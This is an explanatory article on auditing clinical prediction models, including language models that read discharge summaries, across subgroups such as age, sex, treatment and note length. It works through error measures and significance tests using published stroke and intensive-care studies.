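# Subgroup performance audits of clinical prediction models: why error can rise with patient age and with note length

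## What a subgroup audit measures

A clinical prediction model is a rule, statistical model or AI system that estimates whether a patient has a disease now or what will happen to them later. Examples include the Framingham score for cardiovascular disease and FRAX, which estimates the risk of hip and other osteoporotic fractures. Researchers publish thousands of new models a year. The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), a guideline on how to report such work, reports at least 731 studies of covid-19 models from the first twelve months of the pandemic.

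Developers test a model on patients whose outcomes they already know and usually report its overall performance. A subgroup audit splits the same patients by sex, age, treatment or note length and measures the model's error in each group. *COPE* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2025) did this for a language model that predicts disability three months after a stroke. It found somewhat larger errors for patients over 80, patients who had a clot removed through a catheter, and patients with long hospital summaries. These gaps are a reason to look further. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026), which proposes a related kind of audit, states that such a tool cannot by itself establish that a model is biased or unsafe.

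### From a discharge summary to a prediction

A discharge summary is the document a hospital team writes when a patient leaves. It records why the patient came in, what the tests found, what the team did, and where the patient is going next. Older prediction models need someone to extract variables from the summary first, such as age or a stroke severity score. A large language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, can take the summary as input without this step.

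Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them?* gives a rule of thumb that 100 tokens make about 75 English words, so a 2,400-word summary is roughly 3,200 tokens. The summary and the instructions must together fit in the model's context window, the most text it can read at once. Researchers often set a tighter limit. Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better*, used a language model to predict which cancer patients would die within 90 days of leaving hospital. They limited each summary to 3,000 tokens, keeping the first 2,000 and the last 1,000 of any that were longer. This removed the middle of between 37% and 66% of the summaries, depending on the type of cancer.

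The model then computes a probability for every token that could come next, which can be turned into a prediction in two ways. Zhan and colleagues assigned one answer word to survival and another to death, and calculated the risk score by dividing the death word's probability by the sum of the two words' probabilities. If the death word has probability 0.3 and the survival word 0.1, the score is 0.75. The other way is to have the model write its answer as a label or a number. In Liu and colleagues' method, one copy of the model writes out its reasoning about the summary, and a second copy reduces that text to a single disability score.

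Jang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *TRIAGE*, found that when a model writes a rationale before it answers, the rationale often ends with a verdict (the patient "is likely to die"), and the probability of the answer word is then close to 0 or 1. Across 3,228 intensive care patients, one model never gave the likelier answer a probability below 0.9998. Such scores are effectively labels, and they give an auditor almost no basis for ranking one patient above another.

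### The error measures

The outcome in the stroke study is the modified Rankin Scale (mRS), a seven-point disability score that runs from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death). A patient at 2 has a slight disability but manages without help, and one at 4 cannot walk unaided. If a model predicts scores of 1, 3, 2 and 5 for four invented patients whose actual scores are 1, 2, 4 and 6, it is off by 0, 1, 2 and 1 points.

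Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average distance between prediction and outcome, in the units of the outcome:

MAE = sum of |predicted − actual| ÷ number of patients = (0 + 1 + 2 + 1) ÷ 4 = 1.0 point

It ignores direction. Predicting 2 for the patient who ended at 4 costs exactly as much as predicting 6 would have.

Accuracy within one point is the share of patients for whom the model was off by one point or less:

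accuracy within one point = patients with error ≤ 1 ÷ all patients = 3 ÷ 4 = 75%

This is easy to explain to a clinician, but a miss of two points and a miss of five count the same.

Weighted kappa asks how much better the predictions are than luck would make them, with a larger penalty for a larger miss:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average penalty observed ÷ average penalty over every pairing of a prediction with an outcome)

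If the penalty is the distance in points, the observed average is 1.0, the average over all sixteen pairings is 2.0, and kappa is 0.5. If the penalty is the squared distance, kappa for the same four predictions is 1 − 1.5 ÷ 6.125, or 0.76. A kappa reported without its weighting scheme is therefore nearly impossible to interpret. Kappa can also be low for nearly correct predictions in a subgroup whose patients have similar outcomes, because random pairings of predictions and outcomes would be nearly correct too.

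Many clinical outcomes are yes or no, and for those the commonest measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that the model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it:

AUROC = correctly ranked pairs ÷ all pairs of one patient with the outcome and one without

Suppose two patients who died had scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three survivors had 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. There are six ways to pair a patient who died with a survivor, and the model gives the patient who died the higher score in five of them, so the AUROC is 5 ÷ 6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, point out that dividing every risk by 100 would leave the AUROC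 unchanged, even though a woman at extreme risk of cancer would then look safe.

Calibration covers what the AUROC leaves out: whether, among patients with a predicted risk of 20%, about 20% go on to have the outcome. The usual one-number summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). The analyst sorts patients into bins by predicted risk and averages the mismatches:

ECE = sum over bins of (share of patients in the bin × |average predicted risk − observed frequency|)

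Suppose one bin has 80 patients with an average predicted risk of 10%, of whom 12 (15%) die, and another has 20 patients with an average predicted risk of 60%, of whom 8 (40%) die. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.08. The predicted and observed totals are both 20 deaths, so comparing totals would not reveal the errors in each bin. The ECE also depends on how the analyst draws the bins, which is one reason Van Calster and colleagues prefer a plot of predicted against observed risk.

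A language model can rank patients well and still be poorly calibrated. With one wording of the question, the model that Zhan and colleagues tested gave 69% of patients a risk score of 0.5 or more, but only 16% died. Its accuracy at that cut-off was 47%, while a baseline that predicted survival for every patient would have scored 84%. Its AUROC was 0.83, so it ranked patients quite well, but its scores were useless as probabilities. According to *CURA* (2026), a paper on calibrating clinical language models, most studies of these models concentrate on ranking and give calibration little attention, so they would have reported the good ranking and left out the poor calibration.

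F1 applies once a model gives labels instead of scores. It combines precision (the share of alarms that are right) with recall (the share of true cases the model catches):

F1 = 2 × true positives ÷ (2 × true positives + false positives + false negatives)

Van Calster and colleagues evaluate a model for ovarian tumours that, at a 10% risk threshold, caught 414 cancers, missed 20 and raised 164 false alarms. Its F1 is 828 ÷ 1,012, or 0.82. This calculation leaves out the 296 women the model correctly cleared. Counting the benign tumours as the cases to find gives the same predictions an F1 of 0.76. Of the 32 measures they reviewed, F1 was the only one to fail both of their criteria for a sound measure, but it remains common in audits.

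### What an average leaves out

Suppose a model has an MAE of 1.0 on 1,000 stroke patients. It might be off by about a point for everybody. Or it might have an MAE of 0.9 for 900 of them and 1.9 for the other 100:

(900 × 0.9 + 100 × 1.9) ÷ 1,000 = 1.0

The overall figure is the same in both cases, and changes in the small group barely affect it. If the error among those 100 patients rose by another point, to 2.9, the average would only reach 1.1.

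The small size of such a group also makes its own figure imprecise. Auditors express this with a confidence interval (CI), a range of values compatible with the data. They often calculate it with the bootstrap. A computer redraws the patients at random, with repeats allowed, perhaps a thousand times, recalculates the measure on each draw, and reports the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. With few patients, the results vary a lot between draws, so the interval is wide.

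A model's error in a group also depends on case mix, meaning how sick the group's members are, which conditions they have and how varied their outcomes are. Thrombectomy (EVT, for endovascular thrombectomy) is the removal of a clot from a brain artery through a catheter, and doctors use it mainly in severe strokes. Some of these patients recover almost fully and others die, so their outcomes are harder for any model or doctor to predict. Liu and colleagues suggest this as the likely reason for the larger error after thrombectomy. The explanation is reasonable, but the error figures alone cannot confirm it.

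### Three medical tasks, split by patient group

In *One Size Fits None* (2025), Roller, Hahn and colleagues ran this kind of audit on three models. The first uses data from the first 48 hours of a stay in a US intensive care unit to predict death in hospital. The second predicts, at each visit to a German transplant centre, whether a kidney graft will fail within 360 days. The third assigns an urgency colour to patients who arrive by ambulance at a German emergency department, with red the most urgent. The team trained each model once, then grouped the test patients by characteristic and compared the model's performance on each group with its performance on all test patients.

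For the first two tasks they reported AUROC and AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises how precise the alarms are across levels of recall. For triage they used F1.

| Task and measure | All patients | Oldest group | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in intensive care, AUROC / AUPRC | 0.89 / 0.61 | 0.86 / 0.59 (over 75) | 0.90 / 0.65 | 0.88 / 0.57 |
| Kidney graft failure, AUROC / AUPRC | 0.94 / 0.55 | 0.93 / 0.51 (over 75) | 0.95 / 0.61 | 0.94 / 0.49 |
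| Red triage cases, F1 | 0.34 | 0.27 (over 85) | 0.41 | 0.26 |

Performance is worse for older patients in every row, though only slightly in the first two. In triage, the model caught 88% of red cases among patients over 85, compared with 86% overall, but its precision fell from 0.21 to 0.16. Some fall was expected because red cases are rarer in that group (0.9% against 1.4%). The group also had only 16 red cases. For orange, the next most urgent colour, the model missed a larger share of cases among the oldest patients, with recall down from 0.53 to 0.44. A manual check suggested that about 30% of the triage labels were themselves wrong, which limits how far these scores can be trusted.

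The widest gaps were by ethnicity. In the intensive care task, the AUPRC was 0.62 for White patients, 0.45 for Black patients and 0.77 for Hispanic patients. The figure for Hispanic patients is based on 8 deaths among 106 people, and its confidence interval runs from 0.43 to 0.99. Roller and colleagues tested several pairs of groups with a bootstrap and found a significant difference only between White and Black patients, not between men and women, Hispanic and White patients, or White and Asian patients.

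AUPRC also needs careful interpretation because it tends to rise with the frequency of the outcome. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) contains a proof that choosing models by AUPRC favours subgroups where the outcome is more common, if the imbalance between groups is severe enough. In the intensive care test set, Black patients died less often than White patients (9% against 11%), so part of their lower AUPRC may come from the measure. The smaller gap in AUROC (0.86 against 0.89) is consistent with this. Outcome frequency cannot explain the gaps by sex, because women had lower AUPRC in both tasks even though they died slightly more often than men and had slightly more graft failures per record.

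The paper's appendix lists 24 deaths among the 834 test patients over 75, which looks like a misprint. That is a rate of 3%, compared with 17% for the same age group in the training data. The interval around their AUPRC (0.51 to 0.68) is also about as narrow as the one for women, who had 166 deaths, and such a narrow interval is very unlikely with only 24.

### Who uses audits, and what depends on them

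Developers run subgroup audits to find where a model needs work, and hospitals run them before and after they start using a model. In *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) found that 71% of US non-federal acute care hospitals that answered a 2024 survey used predictive AI built into their patient record systems. Of those, 82% had checked at least some of their models for accuracy and 74% had checked at least some for bias, but only 57% had checked all or most of them for bias. Regulators and journal editors also read audits and now have written expectations about them.

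*A Statistical Model for Stroke Outcome Prediction and Treatment Planning* (2016) lists the uses of a stroke prognosis as guiding treatment, setting expectations, planning rehabilitation and choosing participants for trials. An error of two mRS points can be the difference between going home independent and needing help to walk. If the model is too pessimistic about people over 80, a family may hear that recovery is unlikely, and a rehabilitation unit may give the place to someone else. If it is too optimistic, the patient may go home without the help they need. MAE is the same in both cases, so a hospital can use a gap in MAE to see that one group's prognoses are less reliable, but not whether they are too pessimistic or too optimistic.

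An audit of prediction error can miss harm when a model's predictions guide how intensively patients are treated. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that wants to cut back on palliative radiotherapy and reserves it for the patients with the longest predicted survival. The model predicts shorter survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, so they don't get the treatment, even though their tumours respond better to radiation. They die sooner than they would have with radiotherapy, which fits the model's predictions, and its AUROC after deployment is as good as before or better. The same can happen to a group that received poor care in the past. If a model accurately predicts poor outcomes for the group's members, clinicians may hold back treatment, the predictions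 come true, and an audit could show no gap in prediction error.

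## Choosing the subgroups, the cut points and the error measure

Before calculating any error, an auditor decides which attributes to split on, what counts as one case, where each group starts and ends, and which measure to use. Research teams make these decisions differently, so two audits of similar models can disagree even if neither contains a mistake.

### Attributes and units

Auditors usually choose an attribute for one of two reasons. They include sex, age and ethnicity because a model that works worse for one of these groups may treat its members unfairly, whatever the cause. They include treatment or note length because they suspect it affects how well the model works. The choice also depends on what the database holds, or what the auditors believe it holds. Anderson, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *Paging Dr. GPT*, audited models built on MIMIC, a public database of records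 from a Boston hospital. They split patients only by sex and age, and said that MIMIC has no information on race or ethnicity. But Jones, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Examining Imbalance Effects on Performance and Demographic Fairness of Clinical Language Models*, took race and ethnicity from the same database, so the earlier-mentioned audit could have included them.

The auditor also has to decide whether to count each patient or each document as one case. Jones and colleagues had 331,794 discharge summaries from 145,915 patients, or just over two each on average. Suppose nine patients have one summary each, and a model is off by 1 point on each of them. A tenth patient has six summaries, and the model is off by 2 points on every one. The MAE is 1.4 per summary but 1.1 per patient. The per-summary figure reflects the error a clinician reading the predictions would see, but it gives most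 weight to people who are often in hospital.

Several records from one person also carry less information than as many records from different people, because the model tends to repeat its mistakes on the same person. Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, used a diabetes dataset with 73,988 admissions from 55,157 people. Treating repeat admissions from one person as independent makes a confidence interval too narrow. An auditor can resample whole patients in the bootstrap instead of single records, or keep only each patient's first admission, as Anderson and colleagues did. Keeping only first admissions is simpler, but it leaves out later stays, and patients who keep coming back may be the ones whose outcomes a hospital most wants to predict.

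### Where a group starts and ends

Sex is already categorical, but an auditor has to divide age, stroke severity and note length into bands. The cut points can come from medical practice. Zihni, Cisek and colleagues (2026), in *From Continuous Predictors to Clinical Thresholds*, took theirs from earlier stroke research. Their age bands were under 65, 65 to 79, and 80 or over. Their bands for the NIHSS, a scale of stroke symptom severity, were under 6, 6 to 15, and 16 or over.

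Cut points can also come from the sample. Liu and colleagues cut note length into quarters by word count, alongside four fixed age bands. Each quarter has the same number of patients, so the error figures are about equally precise, but the cut points differ between hospitals. A 2,900-word summary was in the longest quarter at Stanford and might be average somewhere else. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Short-Term Symptom Changes and Behavioral Subtypes of Depression and Anxiety*, split 95 volunteers at their median age of 27, so their "older" group starts at 28. In other audits the oldest group starts at 65, at 90, or just over 75, 80 or 85. A patient aged exactly 80 is in the second-oldest band of the stroke audit by Liu and colleagues but would be in the oldest band of Zihni and colleagues. Anyone comparing two findings about "older patients" first has to check which ages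 each group covers.

Medians and quarters depend on the patients' ages or note lengths but not on the model's errors, so an auditor cannot tune them to produce a gap. Choosing a cut point after seeing the errors is much less reliable. An auditor who tries cuts at 70, 75, 80 and 85 and reports the widest gap will tend to pick whichever cut puts the patients who happen to have large errors on one side. Two such patients can noticeably change the result for a small group. If the model is off by 1 point for 18 patients in a group of 20 and by 4 points for the other two, the group's MAE is 1.3, compared with 1.0 without those two. The usual protection is to write down the groups, the cut points and the reasons for them before looking at any errors, and to label anything added later as exploratory. Cuts prespecified in this way can still be poor. Kim and colleagues accept that a median split in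 a sample aged 19 to 54 may not reflect any biologically meaningful difference.

Banding also discards information, because it treats a patient of 66 and a patient of 79 as identical. Zihni and colleagues measured this loss by training models to predict disability after a stroke, first with exact values for age, severity, blood pressure and other variables, and then with bands. Among 1,981 patients who had a clot-dissolving drug, the AUROC fell from 0.807 to 0.785, a significant drop. In two smaller groups of about 500 patients each, it fell from 0.820 to 0.802 and from 0.812 to 0.797. Zihni and colleagues report that these two drops were not statistically significant, but they are nearly as large as the first, so the smaller samples are a likelier explanation than a real difference between the groups. The experiment banded a model's inputs rather than an auditor's groups, but the same information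 is lost.

The alternative is to plot each patient's error against age and draw a smooth curve through the points. Van Calster and colleagues discuss the same choice for calibration plots. The appearance of a grouped plot depends on how the analyst forms the groups, which can combine patients with very different predicted risks. A curve depends on the smoothing method and is unreliable at the ends, where there are few patients. It is still better for seeing whether error climbs steadily with age or jumps after 80, which four bands cannot show. Bands are easier to report and to use. Eight of the twelve stroke clinicians whom Zihni and colleagues consulted said that exact values for variables such as blood pressure added unnecessary detail. An auditor with enough patients can show the curve and give the figures for prespecified bands.

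Note length can be measured in words or tokens. A summary's word count is the same for every model, but its token count depends on how the model splits text. Words are better if the auditor treats length as a sign of a complicated hospital stay or wants to compare several models on the same groups. Tokens are better if the auditor suspects that the model cannot read the whole note, and the natural cut point is then the model's input limit. In the cancer study that kept only 3,000 tokens of each summary, a cut at 3,000 separates the notes the model read in full from those that lost their middle, whereas dividing the notes into quarters by length could put both kinds in the same group.

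A model's input limit is useful as a cut point only if some notes fit within it and others exceed it. ClinicalBERT, an older language model that Liu and colleagues used for comparison, reads 512 tokens at a time, or about 380 words. Half of their summaries had roughly 2,400 words or more, so they had to split each one into overlapping pieces, about seven for a summary of that length. A cut at 512 tokens would have put nearly every patient in the same group.

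### Sex

Sex needs no cut point and usually gives two large groups, so it is the easiest breakdown to produce, but it is less easy to interpret. Anderson and colleagues studied 14,011 patients who left a heart intensive care unit alive. They used OpenAI's language model GPT-4o-mini to read each discharge summary and rate the patient's risk of death, risk of readmission and overall health from 1 to 100. They then trained simple statistical models on 70 variables from the patients' records, on GPT's three ratings, or on both, and tested them on the 30% of patients held back for testing.

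| Outcome | Inputs | AUROC, women | AUROC, men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death within 1 year | Records | 0.823 | 0.826 | 0.003 |
| Death within 1 year | Records and GPT | 0.871 | 0.891 | 0.020 |
| Death within 90 days | Records | 0.824 | 0.850 | 0.026 |
| Death within 90 days | Records and GPT | 0.867 | 0.890 | 0.023 |
| Readmission within 90 days | Records | 0.638 | 0.677 | 0.039 |
| Readmission within 90 days | Records and GPT | 0.691 | 0.734 | 0.043 |

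Adding the notes improved predictions of death within a year for both sexes, but more for men, so the gap between men and women grew from almost nothing to 0.02. With GPT's ratings alone, the gap was 0.031. An auditor who looked only at the gap would conclude that the model had become worse, even though it had improved for both sexes. An auditor who tested only the final model would miss that nearly all of the gap appeared when the notes were added. Running the same breakdown on the model before and after a change avoids both mistakes.

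The evidence that notes widen the gap is weak, though. For death within 90 days, in the same patients with the same ratings, the gap narrowed slightly. Anderson and colleagues give no confidence intervals for these figures, and the test set had only about 4,200 people, men and women combined. Their results by age are also mixed. Adding the notes opened a gap of 0.010 in favour of patients under 65 for death within a year, but cut the gap for readmission from 0.028 to 0.008.

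### Treatment

Subgroups defined by treatment differ before any model makes a prediction, because doctors choose who gets each treatment. Thrombectomy, for example, goes mainly to patients with severe strokes. In the registry that Zihni and colleagues used, 60% of the 524 patients who had a thrombectomy were independent after 90 days (a modified Rankin Scale score of 0 to 2), compared with 73% of the 1,981 who had only the clot-dissolving drug and 65% of the 512 who had neither. The thrombectomy patients did worse because they were more severely ill to begin with, not because of the treatment. Zihni and colleagues trained a separate model for each group because they expected different factors to influence the outcome in each.

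Patients can also be "untreated" for different reasons. Some have a stroke too mild to need a thrombectomy, and others arrive too late for one. In the study by Liu and colleagues, doctors had assessed every patient for thrombectomy, so the untreated group includes only people whom specialists considered and turned down. That group is narrower than all stroke patients who did not have the procedure, so the error measured in it may not apply to a general stroke ward.

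It also matters whether the model makes its prediction before or after treatment. A discharge summary describes the thrombectomy, so a model that reads the summary can take it into account. A model that makes its prediction when the patient arrives might predict an mRS of 5, and the patient might end at 2 after doctors remove the clot. The audit would count an error of 3 points, although 5 may have been the right forecast without treatment. The MAE for the thrombectomy group would then partly measure how well thrombectomy works. If doctors had used the predictions to decide whom to treat, the predictions would also have affected which patients were in the group used to test the model.

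If an auditor defines subgroups by something doctors already know at the time of the prediction, such as the severity score, later decisions can't affect which group a patient is in. Treatment can still affect the outcome, so the auditor also has to state whether the model predicts the outcome under usual care or the outcome without treatment.

### Combinations of attributes

A model might do well for women and well for people over 80 but badly for women over 80. Breaking results down by one attribute at a time can miss this, but combining attributes leaves few patients in each group. Liu and colleagues divided patients by sex, two treatment groups, four age bands and four length bands. Crossing these gives 2 × 2 × 4 × 4 = 64 cells, so the test set of 372 patients would average fewer than six per cell. Some cells would hold even fewer, because only 30 patients were under 46 and only 84 had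 no thrombectomy. If the attributes were unrelated, the cell for women under 46 with no thrombectomy and the longest summaries would hold, on average, less than one person.

Larger datasets have the same problem. Herlihy and colleagues drew a test set of 5,000 records from their diabetes data. It included 2,689 records for women and 620 for women aged 80 or over, but only 6 for Hispanic women in that age band. Of the 32 combinations of sex, age band and ethnicity, 8 had fewer than 10 records and nearly half had fewer than 25. Auditors usually drop such small groups or merge them into an "other" category, so nobody checks the model on these patients.

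Herlihy and colleagues instead estimate all the cells together. Their estimate for a cell starts from a common level and adds an adjustment for the cell's sex, one for its age band, one for its ethnicity, and one for that exact combination. A computer chooses the adjustments to minimise

sum over cells of ((estimate − raw figure)² ÷ variance of the raw figure) + λ × total size of the adjustments

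Raw figures from small cells have a large variance, so they get less weight. λ sets how much evidence is needed for an adjustment. At zero, every cell keeps its raw figure, and at a very high value, every cell gets the same one. The method uses the value in between that works best on held-out data. In repeated samples from the full dataset, where the true values were known, the estimates were much closer to them than the raw figures were, especially for cells of 25 records or fewer. The confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower and still contained the true value about as often as they should.

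A drawback of this method is that the estimate for a very small subgroup comes mostly from data on other people. If the model failed six elderly Hispanic women in a way it failed nobody else, the method would probably shrink their estimated error so much that the failure would not show.

### Letting the data find the groups

An auditor can also let an algorithm choose the groups. In *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) group patients into "pockets", sets of patients who are similar in the features that predict the outcome. They first split the data at random, keeping each hospital's records together when the hospital is known, then use one part to find the pockets and another to test the model in them.

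On the first part they train a random forest, which consists of a few hundred decision trees that each sort patients into groups by their features. Two patients count as similar if many of the trees put them in the same final group. Since the trees mostly split on features that help predict the outcome, irrelevant differences between patients have little effect. The algorithm links each patient to the 30 or so most similar ones and turns clusters of linked patients into pockets. A second, simpler set of pockets is for errors that vary with one strong predictor. They don't use the patients' sex or race, or the errors of the model under test, to form the pockets.

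Modenesi and colleagues then hold the pockets fixed, assign the patients from the second part to them, and calculate the average of predicted minus observed outcome in each. They also calculate how much this average differs between demographic groups within a pocket. They require at least 100 records in every group they compare, and at least 10 expected events if the outcome is yes/no. They report pockets that fall short as untested. They widen all the confidence intervals together to keep the chance of any false alarm across the audit at about 5%.

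In simulations with an error planted for one demographic group, the method located the error better than the best alternative grouping in 15 of 17 scenarios. It did badly when the error depended on a feature unrelated to the outcome, because the forest does not use such features. When patients came in 150 clusters with correlated outcomes, the audit of average errors raised false alarms in 9% of runs, well above the target.

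They also applied it to synthetic data based on a commercial score that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The score was built to predict costs, so Modenesi and colleagues converted it into a prediction of how many chronic conditions a patient had. Overall, the average prediction was 1.35 conditions and the observed average was 1.36. But the score under-predicted by 0.78 conditions in one of five pockets, which held a third of the records and consisted of patients with high blood pressure and many earlier conditions. It over-predicted by 0.19 to 0.72 in the other four. The under-predicted pocket held 49% of the records for Black patients and 33% of those for White patients. Within that pocket, the score under-predicted by 0.61 conditions more for Black patients than for White patients. A breakdown by race alone would have combined these two differences into one gap.

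A second test used APACHE IVa, a score that predicts death in hospital for intensive care patients. Across 20,923 stays, it predicted 11.0% mortality, and 8.1% of patients died. Much of the overprediction was in a low-risk pocket with half of the stays, where it predicted 5.4% mortality and 2.4% died. In a moderate-risk pocket, it predicted 5.7% and 5.4% died. Modenesi and colleagues label this analysis exploratory because they added it after looking at the test data.

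This approach needs far more patients than most clinical studies have. If an auditor split the 372 stroke patients in half, 186 would be left for testing. With a minimum of 50 patients per pocket, which Modenesi and colleagues used in their smaller simulations, that allows at most three pockets. Pockets are also harder to act on. Any ward can recognise "patients over 80", but a pocket's name only summarises its typical members. For a small test set, a few prespecified groups are the better choice. With tens of thousands of records, searching for pockets as well is worthwhile, because nobody would have thought to prespecify some of them.

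### How the error measure changes the verdict

Kim and colleagues collected two weeks of smartphone data, such as screen time, app use and distance travelled, from their 95 volunteers. They trained one model to predict whether a person's anxiety score would rise, fall or stay the same, and another to do this for depression.

| Model and measure | Aged 27 or under | Over 27 |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety, accuracy | 0.50 | 0.70 |
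| Anxiety, AUROC | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Anxiety, F1 | 0.49 | 0.72 |
| Depression, accuracy | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Depression, AUROC | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Depression, F1 | 0.58 | 0.70 |

The anxiety model is much less accurate for younger people, but its AUROC is almost the same for both age groups. For depression, accuracy is higher in one age group and AUROC is higher in the other. Accuracy is the share of labels that are correct, so it can be high in a group where most people have the same label, even if the model is poor at telling them apart. About half of the volunteers had no change in their anxiety score, so always guessing "no change" would have been right about half the time. Such guessing does not improve AUROC. None of these gaps was statistically significant, and even the 20-point gap in accuracy had a P value of 0.12. The study is good evidence that the choice of measure matters, but not that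 the model works worse for younger people.

Jones and colleagues found a starker case with much more data. They trained language models to assign diagnosis codes to discharge summaries, where one summary can need several codes. One model, GatorTron, got the whole set of codes exactly right for 27% of patients aged 18 to 29 and 3% of those aged 90 or over. Between the same two age groups, its F1, which gives credit for each correct code, rose from 0.44 to 0.63, and its AUROC fell slightly, from 0.95 to 0.93. Jones and colleagues suggest that younger patients have fewer or simpler diagnoses, which makes a perfect match easier.

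They also summarised each attribute by adding up how far each group's result was from the overall result. For GatorTron's accuracy, this came to 39.3 points for age and 2.0 for sex. The sum grows with the number of groups, and there were five age bands but two sexes. The average difference per group was 7.9 points for age and 1.0 for sex, so age still had the larger differences, but by a factor of about eight rather than twenty.

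An auditor can settle most of these choices in advance by asking what people will do with the prediction. MAE is suitable if the model predicts a score, such as the mRS, that a family or rehabilitation team will plan around. MAE doesn't show whether predictions are too high or too low, so the auditor should also report the average signed error.

If a hospital will use the model to rank patients, AUROC is the natural measure, but the AUROC for women measures only how well the model ranks women against other women. A hospital with 50 places in a follow-up clinic ranks women and men together. A model could rank well within each sex but score every woman too low, so that few women would get a place. Herlihy and colleagues therefore also considered a hospital that refers the 20% of patients with the highest scores. They calculated what share of each group it would refer and what share of the patients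 who were later readmitted it would miss.

If people will read the model's output as a probability, the auditor needs a calibration plot for each subgroup. Van Calster and colleagues made separate plots for women before and after menopause when they tested the ovarian tumour model.

If the model leads to a yes/no decision, the cut-off matters as much as the model. The three stroke models of Zihni and colleagues had nearly the same AUROC, between 0.81 and 0.82. With no adjustment of the cut-off, they caught 62% of the poor outcomes after thrombectomy, 39% after the clot-dissolving drug alone and 51% with neither. For decisions, Van Calster and colleagues recommend net benefit, which subtracts the harm of false alarms from the benefit of the cases caught:

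net benefit = true positives ÷ n − (false positives ÷ n) × t ÷ (1 − t)

Here n is the number of patients and t is the risk at which doctors would act. A threshold of 10% means accepting up to nine unnecessary operations for each cancer treated, so each false alarm subtracts one ninth of what a caught cancer adds. For the ovarian model's 414 caught cancers and 164 false alarms among 894 women, this gives 0.463 − 0.183 ÷ 9, or 0.44. Operating on every woman would give 0.43, so the model adds little at this threshold.

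Net benefit can never be higher than the frequency of the outcome, so a group with a lower cancer rate can have a lower net benefit even if the model is perfect for it. Within each group, an auditor should therefore compare the model's net benefit with that of treating everyone and of treating no one, rather than compare net benefit between groups.

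## Testing whether a gap is larger than chance: a stroke audit worked through

Subgroups will have somewhat different errors even if a model works equally well for everyone, so an auditor has to check whether a gap is larger than chance would produce. The stroke study by Liu and colleagues is a good example to practise on because they published a confidence interval for the error in every subgroup but no tests between subgroups. A reader can work out approximate tests from the intervals.

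### How the study worked

Liu and colleagues identified 1,462 patients with acute ischaemic stroke (a stroke caused by a blocked artery) in a Stanford University Hospital registry. They excluded 937 who had no mRS score from around 90 days after discharge. They also excluded 61 who died in hospital, because the discharge summary would already state the outcome. Of the remaining 464 patients, they used 92 to try out different instructions for the model and tested it on the other 372.

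The missing scores affect all the results that follow, because a confidence interval covers only chance variation among patients like those in the test, and 64% of the original patients could not be included. If frail patients over 80 were harder to reach at 90 days, the audit describes only the ones the hospital could reach. Other stroke datasets have the same problem. Kapoor, Alyakin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Predict Functional Outcomes after Acute Ischemic Stroke*, had no 90-day score for 84% of the patients in a New York registry whose admission notes they could find.

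Both copies of the model, one to reason and one to extract the score, are LLaMA-3-8B, an openly available language model, with no further training. The instructions for the first copy tell it to act as an experienced stroke neurologist, define the seven mRS levels, and ask for the most likely score with a short rationale. If the rationale ends with "1 or 2", the second copy has to choose the more likely score.

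The method had an MAE of 1.01 (95% CI 0.92 to 1.11). Its predictions were within one point for 74.4% of patients and exactly right for 32.8%. OpenAI's much larger GPT-4.1, using the same two steps, had an MAE of 1.00. The other comparators had higher MAEs, with 1.20 for LLaMA-3-8B without the reasoning step, 1.24 for ClinicalBERT, and 1.28 for a conventional model trained on variables from the summaries, such as age and stroke severity.

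### The subgroup results

| Group | Patients | MAE | 95% CI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 206 | 0.99 | 0.86–1.12 |
| Women | 166 | 1.04 | 0.90–1.18 |
| No thrombectomy | 84 | 0.80 | 0.62–0.99 |
| Thrombectomy | 288 | 1.07 | 0.97–1.18 |
| Summary under 1,958 words | about 93 | 0.87 | 0.69–1.05 |
| 1,958–2,389 words | about 93 | 1.03 | 0.86–1.21 |
| 2,390–2,843 words | about 93 | 1.06 | 0.86–1.27 |
| Over 2,843 words | about 93 | 1.09 | 0.90–1.28 |
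| Under 46 years | 30 | 1.03 | 0.70–1.40 |
| 46–64 years | 106 | 0.90 | 0.76–1.05 |
| 65–80 years | 153 | 0.91 | 0.77–1.07 |
| Over 80 years | 83 | 1.32 | 1.11–1.55 |

The auditor needs to test the gap itself instead of using the common shortcut of checking whether two intervals overlap. The thrombectomy intervals overlap between 0.97 and 0.99, but the calculation below shows that the gap between the groups is significant at the usual 5% level. *Introduction to Trial‐Level Subgroup Analysis*, a tutorial on clinical trials, likewise explains that a significant drug effect in one subgroup but not in another is no evidence that the effect differs between them.

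### From intervals to a test

A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, so its full width is 3.92 standard errors. The standard error measures how much a figure would vary between samples of the same size. Two steps then lead to the test:

standard error of a group = (upper limit − lower limit) ÷ 3.92

z = gap ÷ √(first standard error² + second standard error²)

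For thrombectomy, the standard errors are 0.21 ÷ 3.92 = 0.054 and 0.37 ÷ 3.92 = 0.094, which combine to 0.108. The gap is 1.07 − 0.80 = 0.27, so z is 0.27 ÷ 0.108 = 2.5. If the model were equally accurate in both groups, a gap at least this large in either direction would turn up in about 1.3% of samples, which is the p-value.

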